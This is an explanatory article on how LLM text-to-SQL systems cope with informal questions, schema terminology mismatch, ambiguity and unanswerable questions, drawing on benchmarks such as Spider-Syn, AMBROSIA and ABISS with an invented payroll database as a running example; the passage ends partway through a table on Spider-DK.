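# Informal questions and mismatched names: how robust are LLM systems that turn questions into database programs?

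## How a question becomes a program, and where names matter

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from a database, so that people can get answers without learning to write queries. SQL's developers originally intended it for business people, but *A Comparative Survey of Recent Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2019) reports that even technically skilled users often struggle to write a correct query, because they have to know the exact layout of the database and how its tables connect. Attempts to let people type ordinary questions instead go back to the 1970s. Early systems used hand-written rules, while most current ones use large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and can write both prose and code.

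Data analysis more widely uses the same arrangement. *LLM/Agent-as-Data-Analyst* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model turns a request into SQL or other executable code, which then runs on the data. A user who cannot read the code sees only what it returns.

A relational database stores data in tables with named columns, and each row is one record. The schema describes the tables and columns, including their names, types and links. An identifier is the name of a table or column exactly as it appears in the schema. The people who build a database choose its identifiers, usually for their own convenience. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) observe in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* that these names are often abbreviations and hard to understand.

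### An invented payroll database

The following database is invented for illustration. It has three tables:

```
EMP  (emp_no, nm, dept_cd)
DEPT (dept_cd, dept_nm)
PAY  (emp_no, sal_amt, eff_dt)
```

EMP lists the employees, each with a number, a name and a department code. DEPT gives the name for each code. PAY has one row for every salary an employee has ever had, with the amount and the date it took effect. The shared column `emp_no` connects a person to a salary, and the shared column `dept_cd` connects a person to a department.

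A manager types: "who's making the most in sales right now?" A correct query would be:

```sql
SELECT e.nm
FROM EMP e
JOIN DEPT d ON d.dept_cd = e.dept_cd
JOIN PAY p  ON p.emp_no = e.emp_no
WHERE d.dept_nm = 'Sales'
  AND p.eff_dt = (SELECT MAX(p2.eff_dt)
                  FROM PAY p2
                  WHERE p2.emp_no = e.emp_no
                    AND p2.eff_dt <= CURRENT_DATE)
ORDER BY p.sal_amt DESC
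LIMIT 1;
```

The SELECT line states what to return, here a name. The FROM and JOIN lines combine the three tables through their shared columns. The WHERE condition keeps only people in the Sales department, and the inner query picks out, for each of them, the most recent pay row that has already come into force. The last two lines sort what remains by salary and keep the top row. (If two people tie, this query returns only one of them.)

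### From question to running code

*A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) starts from how a human database administrator handles a user's question. The administrator works out what the user wants, searches the schema and the stored data for the relevant tables, columns and values, and then writes the SQL. LLM systems mostly follow the same order, sometimes in separate modules and sometimes within a single prompt.

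The model first needs the schema, which the system supplies as text, often with column descriptions or a few sample rows. The payroll database's schema takes three lines, but a company's data warehouse may have thousands of columns. According to *DexterSQL* (2026), supplying all of them includes irrelevant columns, makes similar ones easier to confuse, and makes the resulting SQL less reliable.

The next step is schema linking, which matches words in the question to the tables, columns and stored values they refer to. Some definitions are narrower, such as that in *An Investigation Between Schema Linking and Text-to-SQL Performance* (2021), which counts only links to table and column names. In *DIN-SQL* (2023), an early system that split the task into a series of LLM prompts, linking also included extracting values from the question for the query's conditions. Linking was the largest category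 of failure for the LLM in that work.

In a large database, linking also acts as a filter, keeping the tables and columns that look relevant and discarding the rest before the system writes the final SQL. *AttnLink* (2026) points out that a few extra columns usually do little harm, whereas later steps have little chance to recover a discarded one. *DexterSQL* guards against such losses by drafting preliminary queries and adding back any table or column that these show to be missing.

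The system must also match the values stored in the database. The manager's lower-case "sales" has to become the string `'Sales'`, exactly as it is stored. If `dept_nm` contained `'SLS'` instead, the condition in the query above would match no rows. No prompt can hold every cell of a large database, so some systems build a search index over the stored values and retrieve those closest to the words of the question. Liu and colleagues note that the index takes time to build and needs updating whenever the data change.

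Some systems next write down the request in an intermediate representation, a structured statement of what the user is asking that comes before the final code. For the payroll question it might look like this:

```
return:  EMP.nm
rank by: PAY.sal_amt, highest first, keep 1
filter:  DEPT.dept_nm = 'Sales'
time:    pay row in force today
```

Liu and colleagues describe two main designs. One is a simplified language resembling SQL, such as SemQL, which drops the FROM, JOIN and GROUP BY clauses so the model doesn't have to specify how the tables connect. The other is a sketch, a query with empty slots for the model to fill. Many recent systems use neither and write SQL directly. All of these approaches need the right identifiers, because using the wrong column produces a well-formed query that retrieves the wrong data.

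Finally, the system runs the code. It may return the result to the user or use the outcome to revise the query, since an error message or an empty result suggests that something went wrong. In an agentic setting, this step becomes a loop in which the model can inspect the database, run queries and revise them before it answers.

### Where the payroll question goes wrong

Three expressions in the manager's question do not line up with the schema, each for its own reason.

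The system has to match "making" to `sal_amt`, although the two have no useful letters in common. They are connected by meaning, since to make money is to earn it, earnings are a salary, and `sal` is short for salary. Early linking methods compared strings, and Liu and colleagues note that such methods struggle with synonyms. An LLM can make these connections using its general knowledge of English and of how programmers abbreviate.

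The word "sales" refers to a department, so it should be linked to a value stored in `dept_nm`. But splitting `sal_amt` at its underscore gives `sal`, which is also contained in "sales". A linker that accepts one string as a match whenever another contains it, as some early ones did, would connect the word to the salary column. This wrong link seems more plausible because the question is also about salaries.

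"Right now" corresponds to no identifier, and the schema doesn't state the rule needed to interpret it. An employee's current salary is the one in the row with the latest `eff_dt`, excluding any raise that the payroll office has entered in advance. Someone who works with the table knows this, but a newcomer, human or machine, has to infer it from PAY's date column and the possibility of several rows for one person.

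Suppose a model finds the salary column but takes "sales" as one more reference to it, and overlooks the date. It might write:

```sql
SELECT e.nm
FROM EMP e
JOIN PAY p ON p.emp_no = e.emp_no
ORDER BY p.sal_amt DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

This is valid SQL. Every identifier in it exists, and it returns one name, which is what the manager expects to see. A few invented rows, shown here with the three tables already joined, make the damage visible:

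| nm | dept_nm | sal_amt | eff_dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortiz | Sales | 71,000 | 2024-01-01 |
| Ortiz | Sales | 64,000 | 2026-03-01 |
| Banerjee | Sales | 68,000 | 2025-01-01 |
| Lindqvist | Engineering | 90,000 | 2025-01-01 |

On any day after the start of March 2026, the right answer is Banerjee. The faulty query returns Lindqvist, an engineer. Restoring the department condition but still ignoring the date returns Ortiz, because of a salary Ortiz no longer earns. Both errors are silent, meaning that the program runs and its output looks plausible, but it answers a different question. If the model had invented a column called `salary`, the database would have rejected the query and the system could have tried again. These two queries produce neither an error message nor an empty result, so nothing prompts a second attempt.

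### Informal, mismatched, ambiguous, unanswerable

The manager's question is hard in more than one way. Informal phrasing means that the wording is short, incomplete, colloquial or ungrammatical. Terminology mismatch means that the question and the schema use different words for the same thing. Either can occur without the other, since a user can phrase a question informally using the schema's terms or formally using different ones.

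| Wording (invented) | Informal? | Other words than the schema? | Queries that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "who's making the most in sales right now?" | yes | yes | one, given the rule about dates |
| "Which employee in the Sales department currently earns the most?" | no | yes | one, given the rule about dates |
| "nm w/ top sal_amt, dept_nm Sales, latest eff_dt up to today" | yes | no | one |
| "Which employees in the Sales department have received a raise recently?" | no | yes | several |
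| "Which employee in the Sales department has taken the most sick leave?" | no | yes | none |

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) provides the definition needed for the last column. It is based on which SQL queries correctly answer a question, given the database and any outside knowledge the system has received, such as a data dictionary or a company policy. A question is ambiguous if at least two non-equivalent queries answer it correctly, and unanswerable if none does. Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible state of the database. In the paper's example of a university database, "List recent courses" is ambiguous because nothing specifies how recent a course must be, and a request for a list of administrative staff is unanswerable because the database has no data on them.

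On this definition, ambiguity depends on the database as well as the wording. *ARCS* (2026) places it in the friction between the language and a specific schema, and separates column ambiguity, where a phrase fits several columns, from value ambiguity, where it fits several values within a column. In the payroll question, "making" is a mismatch but hardly ambiguous while `sal_amt` is the only amount of money in the database. If the database also had a `bonus_amt` column, the word would have two defensible readings, salary alone or salary plus bonus. If DEPT listed both "Field Sales" and "Inside Sales", the word "sales" would become ambiguous too.

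"Right now" is hard to classify in this scheme. Sullutrone and colleagues call a question unanswerable when its interpretation depends on an objective, domain-specific fact that is in neither the database nor the supplied knowledge, and the rule about effective dates could be such a fact. The question could equally count as ambiguous, because "right now" could mean the latest row on file or the latest row already in force, and these differ if someone enters next year's raise early. Adding the rule to a data dictionary would resolve the difficulty in either case.

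The labels matter because each kind of question needs a different response. A mismatched question still has one correct answer, and a good enough system can find it unaided. Sullutrone and colleagues hold that a system should ask the user what was meant if a question is ambiguous, and explain what information is missing if it is unanswerable. Returning a SQL query instead is a failure in both cases, even if the query runs.

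### How researchers score the result

To test a system, researchers collect questions and pair each with a gold query, which the benchmark treats as correct. They then need a way to compare the system's query with the gold one.

The older method, exact match, compares the text or structure of the two queries. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes its strictest form, in which the queries must be identical, so swapping two conditions in the WHERE clause counts as an error. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used a more forgiving version that splits each query into clauses, treats the contents of each clause as a set so that order doesn't matter, and ignores the values in conditions. Under this version, a payroll query that filtered on `'Engineering'` instead of `'Sales'` would pass. A correct query would probably fail if it found the latest pay row using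 a different construction from the gold query's.

Execution accuracy runs both queries and compares what comes back. Over N questions, with Vₙ the result of the gold query for question n and V̂ₙ the result of the generated one, it is

EX = (1/N) · Σₙ 1(Vₙ = V̂ₙ),

where 1(·) equals 1 if the two results are the same and 0 otherwise. It accepts any correct formulation, and most recent work reports it. Its weakness is coincidence. If every employee in the payroll database had exactly one pay row, already in force, a query without the date condition would return the same name as the gold query and score as correct, and the missing rule would surface only when somebody's salary changed. A stricter variant that Dave and colleagues describe, test-suite accuracy, runs each query on several databases with the same schema but different contents, and requires agreement on all of them.

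Spider and BIRD are two of the three benchmarks that recur throughout the research. Spider, which Yu and colleagues released in 2018, has 10,181 questions on 200 databases from 138 domains, and tests systems on databases they did not see in training. BIRD, which Li and colleagues released in 2023, has 12,751 question-query pairs on 95 larger databases with messier contents, and includes notes on outside knowledge where a question needs them. Dave and colleagues report that the best published execution accuracy on BIRD's test set is 81.67%, compared with 92.96% for the human experts in the original BIRD study.

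*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents 632 tasks from business use, on databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. At its release, the best agent solved 21.3% of them. Systems have since improved. On the XLANG Lab *Spider 2.0* site's leaderboard for a 547-question version, the top entry now scores 90.31%, compared with 23.58% for the lab's own agent using OpenAI's o1-preview model. All such scores depend on the quality of the questions and gold queries, and Jin, Choi and colleagues found annotation errors in 52.8% of the BIRD examples and 66.1% of the Spider 2.0 examples they checked.

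The payroll question could not have appeared in the original Spider. Yu and colleagues replaced abbreviated column names with regular words, turning "stu_id" into "student id", so that systems would only have to interpret the question. They also left out ambiguous questions and questions that need knowledge from outside the database, which rules out "right now". The word "making" would have been unusual too, because column names in Spider usually appear word for word in the question, according to *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (2023).

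## How people phrase questions when they do not know the schema

People who write questions for text-to-SQL benchmarks usually know the database, and some start from a finished SQL query and describe it in words. Their questions are a poor guide to what someone who has never seen the schema would type. In *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks*, Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig (2026) collected questions from people who had never seen the schema.

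### Eighty students and two hidden schemas

The participants were 80 students on a university course in information management. Each read a short description of a database in everyday German, then a problem to solve using the database. The description listed the database's contents but gave no schema. One database covered a company's employees, departments, salaries, job titles and managers. The other covered scientific publications, with their authors, journals, keywords and citations. In one problem the student had to choose a department to work in, and in another to decide which author deserved an award for newcomers. There were three problems per database, and students could enter up to ten questions for each.

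The study ran in two rounds, one before and one after the course's lectures on relational databases and SQL. About two thirds of the students in the first round already had some knowledge of databases from elsewhere.

They produced 887 questions with a mean length of 9.74 words, compared with well over ten for Spider and BIRD. Most had a simple clause structure. The researchers judged 17.5% ungrammatical, even ignoring punctuation and most capitalisation errors. Most of these had spelling or grammar slips, but 35 questions were so badly formed that their meaning was unclear.

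A short question can require a long query. One student wrote, in translation, "Which departments have the least diversity? Name 5." To answer it, a system has to decide what diversity means (the schema has columns for gender and date of birth), find who currently works in each department, compute a measure for every department and rank the results. Machine-written questions, by contrast, tend to be too detailed. Annotators for *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) noticed that generated English questions were much wordier than they expected from real users, and spelled out every detail of the answer.

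### What the questions left out

The researchers also checked whether each question could be translated into SQL. A single clear translation existed for 321 questions. The other 566, just under 64%, were either ambiguous (434) or impossible to translate (132). The lectures made no visible difference: 36.5% of questions were translatable before them and 35.6% after. The list below gives the main causes, and one question could have several.

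| Difficulty | Questions | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Context missing from the question | 166 | "Which journal has publications that match my keywords?" |
| Columns to return not stated | 139 | "Which publications were released in 2025?" |
| Vague filter | 137 | "How many old and new employees are there (date of hire)?" |
| Data not in the database | 111 | "Which author has the best average reader rating?" |
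| Abstract concept | 45 | "Which journals are scientific?" |
| Way of aggregating not stated | 32 | "What are the five top paid departments?" |
| Phrase that fits several parts of the schema | 3 | "Provide me with a list containing 10 frequently cited sources." |

The 64% depends partly on how the study was run and scored. Dörschner and colleagues attribute the missing context to their own method, because the problems put students in a role and the students then wrote as if the system knew their keywords or preferences. The count for return columns depends on a strict rule that an answer must contain nothing beyond what the question requires. Someone who asks which publications came out in 2025 would probably be content with a list of titles, with or without the journal. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025) treats such omissions as ordinary cooperation, in which the user leaves part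 of the work to the system. On that view, many of the 139 are hardly failures of phrasing.

Vague filters and requests for absent data are harder to excuse. Even a generous reading of "old" doesn't establish how many years make an employee old. Students also asked about reader reviews, word counts and employed editors, which the description had not mentioned, apparently because the problem had suggested them.

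The count in the last row is surprisingly low. A phrase that fits several columns is the kind of ambiguity that benchmarks most often test, but it occurred only three times in 887 questions. This is partly because the schemas have only six or seven tables each, and the company database has a single column for money. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* cites two studies with far higher counts. One found ambiguous column names in 11% of queries, and the other found that up to 87% of queries on a Stack Exchange database were underspecified in some way.

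### People reuse the words they have just read

The students mostly repeated the terms used in the description. This contradicts the usual explanation of terminology mismatch, that people who don't know the schema use their own words. The researchers linked 1,558 words in the questions to the main entities of the two databases, such as authors or departments. For managers, the description had used "Führungskraft", which is less common in everyday German than "Manager" or "Abteilungsleiter" (head of department), yet 84.9% of references to managers used a form of "Führungskraft". For each of the other entities, at least 60% of references used the description's word.

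This suggests that pure synonym mismatch depends heavily on what users have read before they ask. If an application introduces its database in the schema's own terms, users will probably adopt many of them, and mismatched entity names should be less common than the usual explanation implies. Some would remain, because up to two in five references to some entities could still use another word.

However, repeating the description helps only if it uses the same words as the schema, and in this study it did not always do so. The description, in translation, uses the words "publications" and "keywords", while the tables are called `paper` and `keyphrase`. A student who repeated the description therefore still used a different word from the identifier, and a German one. If a help page for the payroll database used the word "remuneration", users would repeat it in their questions, and the system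 would have to connect it to `sal_amt`. The author of the help page would then have caused the mismatch.

The finding is also limited to entities, which roughly correspond to tables. It does not cover how people refer to columns, as "making" does in the payroll question. The participants were students on one course who wrote in German. They received the description in advance, so they had recently read wording to copy, unlike an employee who read the documentation a year ago or never.

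### What football fans typed

Fürst, Kosten and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Data Model Robustness of Text-to-SQL Systems*, used questions from FootballDB, a live system that let people query a century of football World Cup data. Several hundred users asked about 6,000 questions during a nine-month deployment around the 2022 tournament. The detailed log, for 21 November to 31 December 2022, lists 5,900 questions, and the system produced SQL for 5,275 of them. Users marked 949 answers as wrong and 174 as right, though people may be more likely to click when an answer annoys them.

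The problems resemble those in the German study. Users asked unrelated, unanswerable and ambiguous questions, wrote in languages other than English, and misspelled players' names in many ways. A misspelled name is a problem of values, because the system must match it to a string in the data. Fürst and colleagues don't give a count for each type of problem, so the log can't be used to check the 64% figure.

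Users in the log often did not use the database's terms. The database recorded a team's result as "runner-up", but users wrote "second place" or "lost in the final" about three times as often as they wrote "runner-up". The table of matches had one column for the "home team" and one for the "away team", but users rarely mentioned either and instead named the teams, as in Brazil against Germany.

The second case involved more than synonyms, because users did not think of a match in terms of home and away sides, as the original schema required. A query for the score of a game between two countries had to allow for either one being the home side, which made it long and awkward.

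In response, the researchers redesigned the schema to have one row per team and match, with separate columns for `winner`, `runner_up`, `third` and `fourth`. They labelled 400 questions by hand for each of three versions of the schema and tested systems on 100 of them. From the first version to the last, ValueNet, the small model behind the live system, rose from 20% to 25%, and a medium-sized model rose from 38% to 41%. The best result for GPT-3.5, the largest model tested, fell from 41% to 38.5%. With 100 test questions, a change of three percentage points represents only three questions. The redesign also changed the structure of the tables and kept `runner_up`, the term that users avoided, so these figures do not isolate the effect of vocabulary.

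The two studies may have produced different results because the students had just read a description, while the fans already had their own way of talking about football. A sales manager asking about pay is more like the fans. Neither study measures how often such a manager's words would differ from the schema of a company database.

### The same words over a different database

The manager's question from the payroll example, "who's making the most in sales right now?", had one sensible reading because the database stored only one kind of money. Suppose the company adds a table with a row for every order, the employee who closed it and its value:

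```
ORDERS (order_no, emp_no, order_dt, amt)
```

The question can now also ask who is bringing in the most revenue. If the manager asks in May 2026 and "right now" means the current quarter, that reading gives:

```sql
SELECT e.nm
FROM EMP e
JOIN ORDERS o ON o.emp_no = e.emp_no
WHERE o.order_dt >= DATE '2026-04-01'
  AND o.order_dt <= CURRENT_DATE
GROUP BY e.emp_no, e.nm
ORDER BY SUM(o.amt) DESC
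LIMIT 1;
```

Suppose Ortiz has closed orders worth 410,000 this quarter, Banerjee has closed orders worth 265,000, and nobody else has closed any. The revenue query returns Ortiz, while the salary query still returns Banerjee. In the revenue query, "making" means bringing in rather than earning, and "sales" means a sum of money rather than a department, so the query no longer uses the DEPT table. "Right now" is also vaguer, since it could mean this week, this month or this quarter.

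Removing tables moves the question again:

| Tables in the database | What the question can mean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EMP, DEPT, PAY | highest salary in the Sales department | terminology mismatch |
| EMP, DEPT, PAY, ORDERS | highest salary, or most revenue | ambiguous |
| EMP, DEPT, ORDERS | most revenue, over an unstated period | vague filter |
| EMP, DEPT | neither | unanswerable |

The wording is the same in all four rows, so the manager, who doesn't know the schema, cannot tell which row applies. The third is the most misleading. A manager who wanted to know about pay would get the name of the top seller, because the data support only the revenue reading, and nothing in the result would show that revenue had been substituted for pay.

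### What benchmarks count as ambiguous or unanswerable

Three benchmarks have shaped research on such questions. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) defines ambiguity much as ABISS does, by counting the non-equivalent queries that answer a question. *SQUAB* (Papicchio, Cagliero and Papotti, 2025) defines both ambiguous and unanswerable questions this way.

Similar definitions of ambiguity can still classify the same question differently. Saparina and Lapata exclude uncertainty about which columns to return, one of the most common difficulties in the German study. "Which publications were released in 2025?" is therefore ambiguous by the German study's definition but not by Saparina and Lapata's, so percentages based on the two are not directly comparable.

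AMBROSIA has 1,277 ambiguous questions of three types. In scope ambiguity, a word such as "each" can be read two ways. "What activities does each gym offer?" can mean a list for each gym or only the activities common to all of them. In attachment ambiguity, it is unclear which words a phrase modifies. If someone asks for screenwriters and editors on a certain contract, the contract condition may apply to both groups or only to the editors. In vagueness, a word such as "issuer" could mean a bank, one of its branches or both.

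AmbiQT, the benchmark that *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* introduced, leaves the questions of Spider alone and alters the databases. Its more than 3,000 examples cover four situations:

- two columns that fit the same word (1,240 examples)
- two tables that fit the same word (1,417)
- information that may or may not require joining a second table (288)
- a total that the database may already store, so that the query need not calculate it (101)

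A natural case of the first would be a question about an arena's capacity when the table has separate columns for standing and seating. But the benchmark's creators produced examples in bulk by having ChatGPT invent synonyms and then duplicating columns or tables under the new names. Saparina and Lapata object that the resulting databases are unrealistic, since a sensible designer would not store the same information twice.

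SQUAB generates tests from whatever table a company supplies. The tests cover ambiguous columns, scope and attachment, and three kinds of unanswerable question, which the paper illustrates with a table of basketball players. A question may need a column that doesn't exist, such as the number of fouls. It may name a calculation that nobody has defined, such as an "efficiency score". Or it may ask for something SQL cannot do, such as predicting the next game's result. The undefined calculation is close to terminology mismatch, because the table may contain all the necessary numbers without defining the term.

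### Whether models notice

In AMBROSIA, a 2024 benchmark, Saparina and Lapata told models that questions might be ambiguous and asked for one query per interpretation. The best model, Llama 3 70B, produced 30.7% of the reference queries for ambiguous questions, compared with 64.5% for unambiguous ones. It found every interpretation for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions, and GPT-4o did so for 0.4%. When a condition could apply to one noun or to both, more than 97% of Llama's correct queries applied it to both.

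Scores have since risen. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompted model with 235 billion parameters recovers 46.2% of the interpretations of ambiguous AMBROSIA questions, while IntentRL, a model trained on that benchmark, recovers 82.4%. But IntentRL writes five queries for every question, even an unambiguous one, so its high score doesn't show that it can tell which questions are ambiguous. Yin and colleagues therefore also measured how often a system returned all the right results and no others, which IntentRL did for 20.2% of 440 questions.

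Their own system reached 49.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It states the most likely interpretation of a question, must then look for another, and keeps both only if their queries return different results. It still missed some obvious ambiguities. For example, when asked what experience the best-paid open position required, it returned `Minimum_Years` and overlooked `Preferred_Years`.

Sullutrone and colleagues tested this more directly by asking ten models to identify the type of each question in ABISS. On average, the models called about half of the ambiguous questions answerable. Across all question types, Claude Haiku 5.5 was right for 79.0% of questions based on BIRD databases and 83.3% of those based on Spider databases, while the weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right for 51.6% and 56.1%. The models had most trouble recognising that something was wrong with a question. Once a model had the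 type right, it named the specific subcategory correctly about 90% of the time.

Models that answer an ambiguous question without asking for clarification also tend to choose the same reading. Where at least five of the ten models leaned towards one interpretation, 94.0% of them leaned towards the same one. Checking whether several models agree is therefore a weak safeguard, because their agreement may reflect a shared default rather than what the user meant.

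Unanswerable questions used to be at least as difficult. On tables from a real enterprise, Papicchio and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini recognised 41% of the questions that needed a missing column and Gemini 1.5 Pro 28%, while two Llama 3.1 models recognised none. The models often guessed at the missing column and wrote an invalid query. Requests that SQL cannot fulfil were easier, and GPT-4o mini recognised 78% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%. The newer models in ABISS do better. Working from their own diagnosis, they gave an acceptable explanation for 82.4% of unanswerable questions on the BIRD databases. The two benchmarks use different questions, so the gap is only a rough measure of progress. *Query Carefully* (2025) lists missing values, ambiguous columns and ambiguous values among the cases that remain difficult to detect.

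Access to the database and to a user does not fully solve the problem. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 both on 171 tasks, with the same model also playing the user. Each task contained an average of 3.6 marked ambiguities, and the agent asked about 2.6 of them. Some of its correct answers therefore rested on unchecked assumptions that happened to be right. When told to list its questions before asking any, the agent planned 4.1 per task and asked 3.3, so it sometimes dropped a question it had planned.

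## Questions that use other words than the schema

A question with a terminology mismatch still has one correct answer, so researchers can measure how often a system finds it. They take a benchmark question, replace the words that refer to tables or columns, and keep the gold query. The robustness gap is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the altered ones. The main tests of this kind on Spider date from 2020 and 2021. The leading systems then were neural networks much smaller than today's LLMs, and they lost a great deal of accuracy on the altered questions.

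### Why early neural systems needed the exact word

Systems such as IRNet and RAT-SQL learned from Spider's training questions and their gold queries. They also compared the words of the question with the names in the schema. When a word matched a name, the network received the match as an extra input, a direct hint about which column to use.

An invented table of employees has the columns `name`, `department` and `salary`. For "What is the average salary in each department?", the matching step links two words to two columns, and the network only has to arrange them in a query. For "What is the average pay in each division?", the matching step finds nothing. The network must then use what it has learned about word meanings to connect "pay" to `salary`, and it has had little training in this because its training questions so often used the column names.

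Deng, Awadallah and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL*, measured how often questions explicitly mention every column that the gold query compares with a value. The share was 39.2% in Spider's development set and no more than 11.4% in any of eight older datasets, each limited to one subject. A network could therefore do well on Spider by matching words in the question to column names, a method that would fail on the older questions.

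### Spider-Syn

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this dependence in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, using Spider-Syn, a modified version of Spider. Four computer science graduate students worked through Spider's questions one subject area at a time. They replaced words for tables and columns and, in 27 cases, words for stored values. Most of the substitutes were fairly common words. The annotators kept "id", "age", "name" and "year" because they are the standard words for what they describe.

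Each substitute had to suit its database. "Flight code" can stand for "flight number", although "code" and "number" are not usually synonyms. "Country" could not replace "nationality" in a database that also recorded where people were born. Where a column called `location` contained only cities, the annotators wrote "city", because someone who had not seen the schema would probably use that word. The annotators then reviewed one another's choices, and native English speakers did a second review.

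Spider's test set was not public at the time, so the researchers tested on the development set of 1,034 questions. The annotators had changed 873 of these and left 161 unchanged. All the systems below were trained on the original Spider. The scores are for exact match, the older measure, which compares the structure of two queries and ignores the values in conditions.

| System | Spider | Spider-Syn | Gap (points) |
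|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5% | 23.6% | 24.9 |
| IRNet | 53.2% | 28.4% | 24.8 |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7% | 33.6% | 29.1 |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7% | 48.2% | 21.5 |

The unchanged questions cannot contribute to the gap, so RAT-SQL with BERT must have lost about 25 points on the changed ones. BERT is a language model pretrained on a large amount of general text. Adding it to RAT-SQL raised accuracy by 7.0 points on Spider and 14.6 on Spider-Syn, so it helped more where the schema's exact words were missing.

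Gan and colleagues also ran an automatic search for substitutes that would mislead RAT-SQL with BERT, using BERT to propose them. Accuracy under this attack was 48.8%, about the same as on Spider-Syn, whose annotators had not set out to trick the systems. A cruder attack, which picked substitutes by the similarity of single words without regard to context, reduced accuracy to 38.0%, but some of its substitutes were hardly synonyms. For example, in a question about which courses are taught on certain days, it replaced "courses" with "trajectory" and "days" with "jour".

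### The right operations with the wrong columns

Gan and colleagues scored each part of the query separately for RAT-SQL with BERT. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a query lacks a required element or contains a wrong one.

| Part of the query | Spider | Spider-Syn |
|---|---|---|
| SELECT (what to return) | 0.910 | 0.699 |
| GROUP BY (how to group rows) | 0.816 | 0.553 |
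| INTERSECT, UNION, EXCEPT (combining two queries) | 0.550 | 0.344 |
| WHERE (conditions) | 0.772 | 0.715 |
| ORDER BY (sorting) | 0.831 | 0.768 |
| Keywords used | 0.897 | 0.876 |
| AND/OR | 0.979 | 0.977 |

The system still chose nearly the same operations, but it often applied them to the wrong columns. Scores for SELECT and GROUP BY, which consist mostly of column names, fell by 0.211 and 0.263, while the score for AND/OR, which contains no names, barely changed. The score for INTERSECT, UNION and EXCEPT also fell sharply, probably because these operators combine two complete queries and a wrong name in either one prevents a match.

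The loss in WHERE was smaller, although conditions also name columns, possibly because a condition usually includes a value and Spider-Syn left almost all values unchanged. If a question mentions France, for example, that value indicates the right column even when the word "country" is absent.

This kind of error can easily go unnoticed. Deng and colleagues give an example from their test set where a user asks for the names of tournaments with more than ten matches. The right column is `tourney_name`, but RAT-SQL with BERT failed to connect it to "tournaments" and selected `first_name` from the players table. The condition on the count was right, so the user would have received a list of first names.

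### Giving each column several names

The method that worked best on Spider-Syn, which Gan and colleagues call multiple-annotation selection, changes names in the schema to match the question and leaves the network unchanged. Someone first lists alternative names for each table and column, such as "nation" for `country`. If a question contains one of these names, the system substitutes it for the original name in the schema it gives the network. A question about nations thus comes with a table called `nation`, and the matching step works again.

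With this defence, RAT-SQL with BERT rose from 48.2% to 62.6% on Spider-Syn, recovering two thirds of what it had lost. But the lists contained the same synonyms that the annotators had used to write the test, and nobody running a real system could know in advance which words users will type. The researchers present this result as an ideal case, and take it as confirmation that most of the failures occurred because words in the questions no longer matched the schema. Their other results are a better guide to what a list achieves in practice.

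| Treatment of RAT-SQL with BERT | Spider | Spider-Syn | BERT attack | Single-word attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 48.2% | 48.8% | 38.0% |
| Lists with the test's own synonyms | 67.4% | 62.6% | 44.5% | 34.2% |
| Lists generated from word similarity | 68.7% | 56.0% | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Training on Spider-Syn's training questions | 67.8% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 49.6% |

The hand-made lists reduced accuracy by about four points on both attacks, where the synonyms came from a different source. The automatically generated lists recovered a little over a third of the loss on Spider-Syn. Their 61.2% against the single-word attack is another ideal case, because the lists and the attack used the same measure of word similarity. Training on altered questions helped on all three altered sets, although about a third of the substitutions in Spider-Syn's development questions also occur in its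 training questions.

Each treatment lowered accuracy on the original questions by between one and two and a half points. Even when a perfect list was used to restore the words, accuracy on Spider-Syn stayed 7.1 points below the untreated system's score on Spider.

### Leaving the column out

Users also refer to a column without naming it. Deng and colleagues' test set, Spider-Realistic, concentrates on such questions. They selected 508 questions from Spider's development set whose queries compare a column with a value or use a column in a clause such as ORDER BY. The paper's first author then rewrote the questions by hand to remove or paraphrase the column names, and kept the gold queries unchanged. A question about the stadium with the highest capacity became one about the stadium "that can accommodate the most people". A request to list singers "ordered by age from the oldest to the youngest"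 no longer named age as the sort column. Afterward, only 1.8% of the questions mentioned every column that their query compares with a value.

Spider-Realistic does not change how questions refer to columns in the SELECT clause, one of the places where Spider-Syn lowered accuracy most. Its questions are also harder overall than those in the full development set, which accounts for part of any drop in accuracy.

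RAT-SQL with BERT had an execution accuracy of 72.3% on Spider's development set and 62.1% on Spider-Realistic. Without matching the question against the stored data, it scored 69.8% and 52.4%. The gap between the two sets was 10.2 points with matching and 17.4 without it, which supports the idea that stored values can make up for a missing column name.

### Knowledge that the question takes for granted

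The 535 questions of Spider-DK, where DK stands for domain knowledge, test something broader than vocabulary. Gan, Chen and Purver (2021), in *Exploring Underexplored Limitations of Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Generalization*, took 270 questions from Spider unchanged and modified 265 so that each requires a piece of unstated knowledge. In some cases they changed the gold query as well. They distinguish five types:

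| What the system must work out | Example | Share of modified questions |
|---|---|---|
| One word stands for two columns | "name" means `firstname` and `lastname` | 28.7% |
| A simple inference | "old to young" means ascending dates of birth | 24.5% |
| A synonym for a stored value | "American" means `'USA'` | 27.5% |
| A word that implies a yes/no condition | "abandoned dogs" means `abandoned_y = 1` | 8.3% |
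| A column name that looks like an SQL function | "max speed" means the column `max_speed` | 12.5% |

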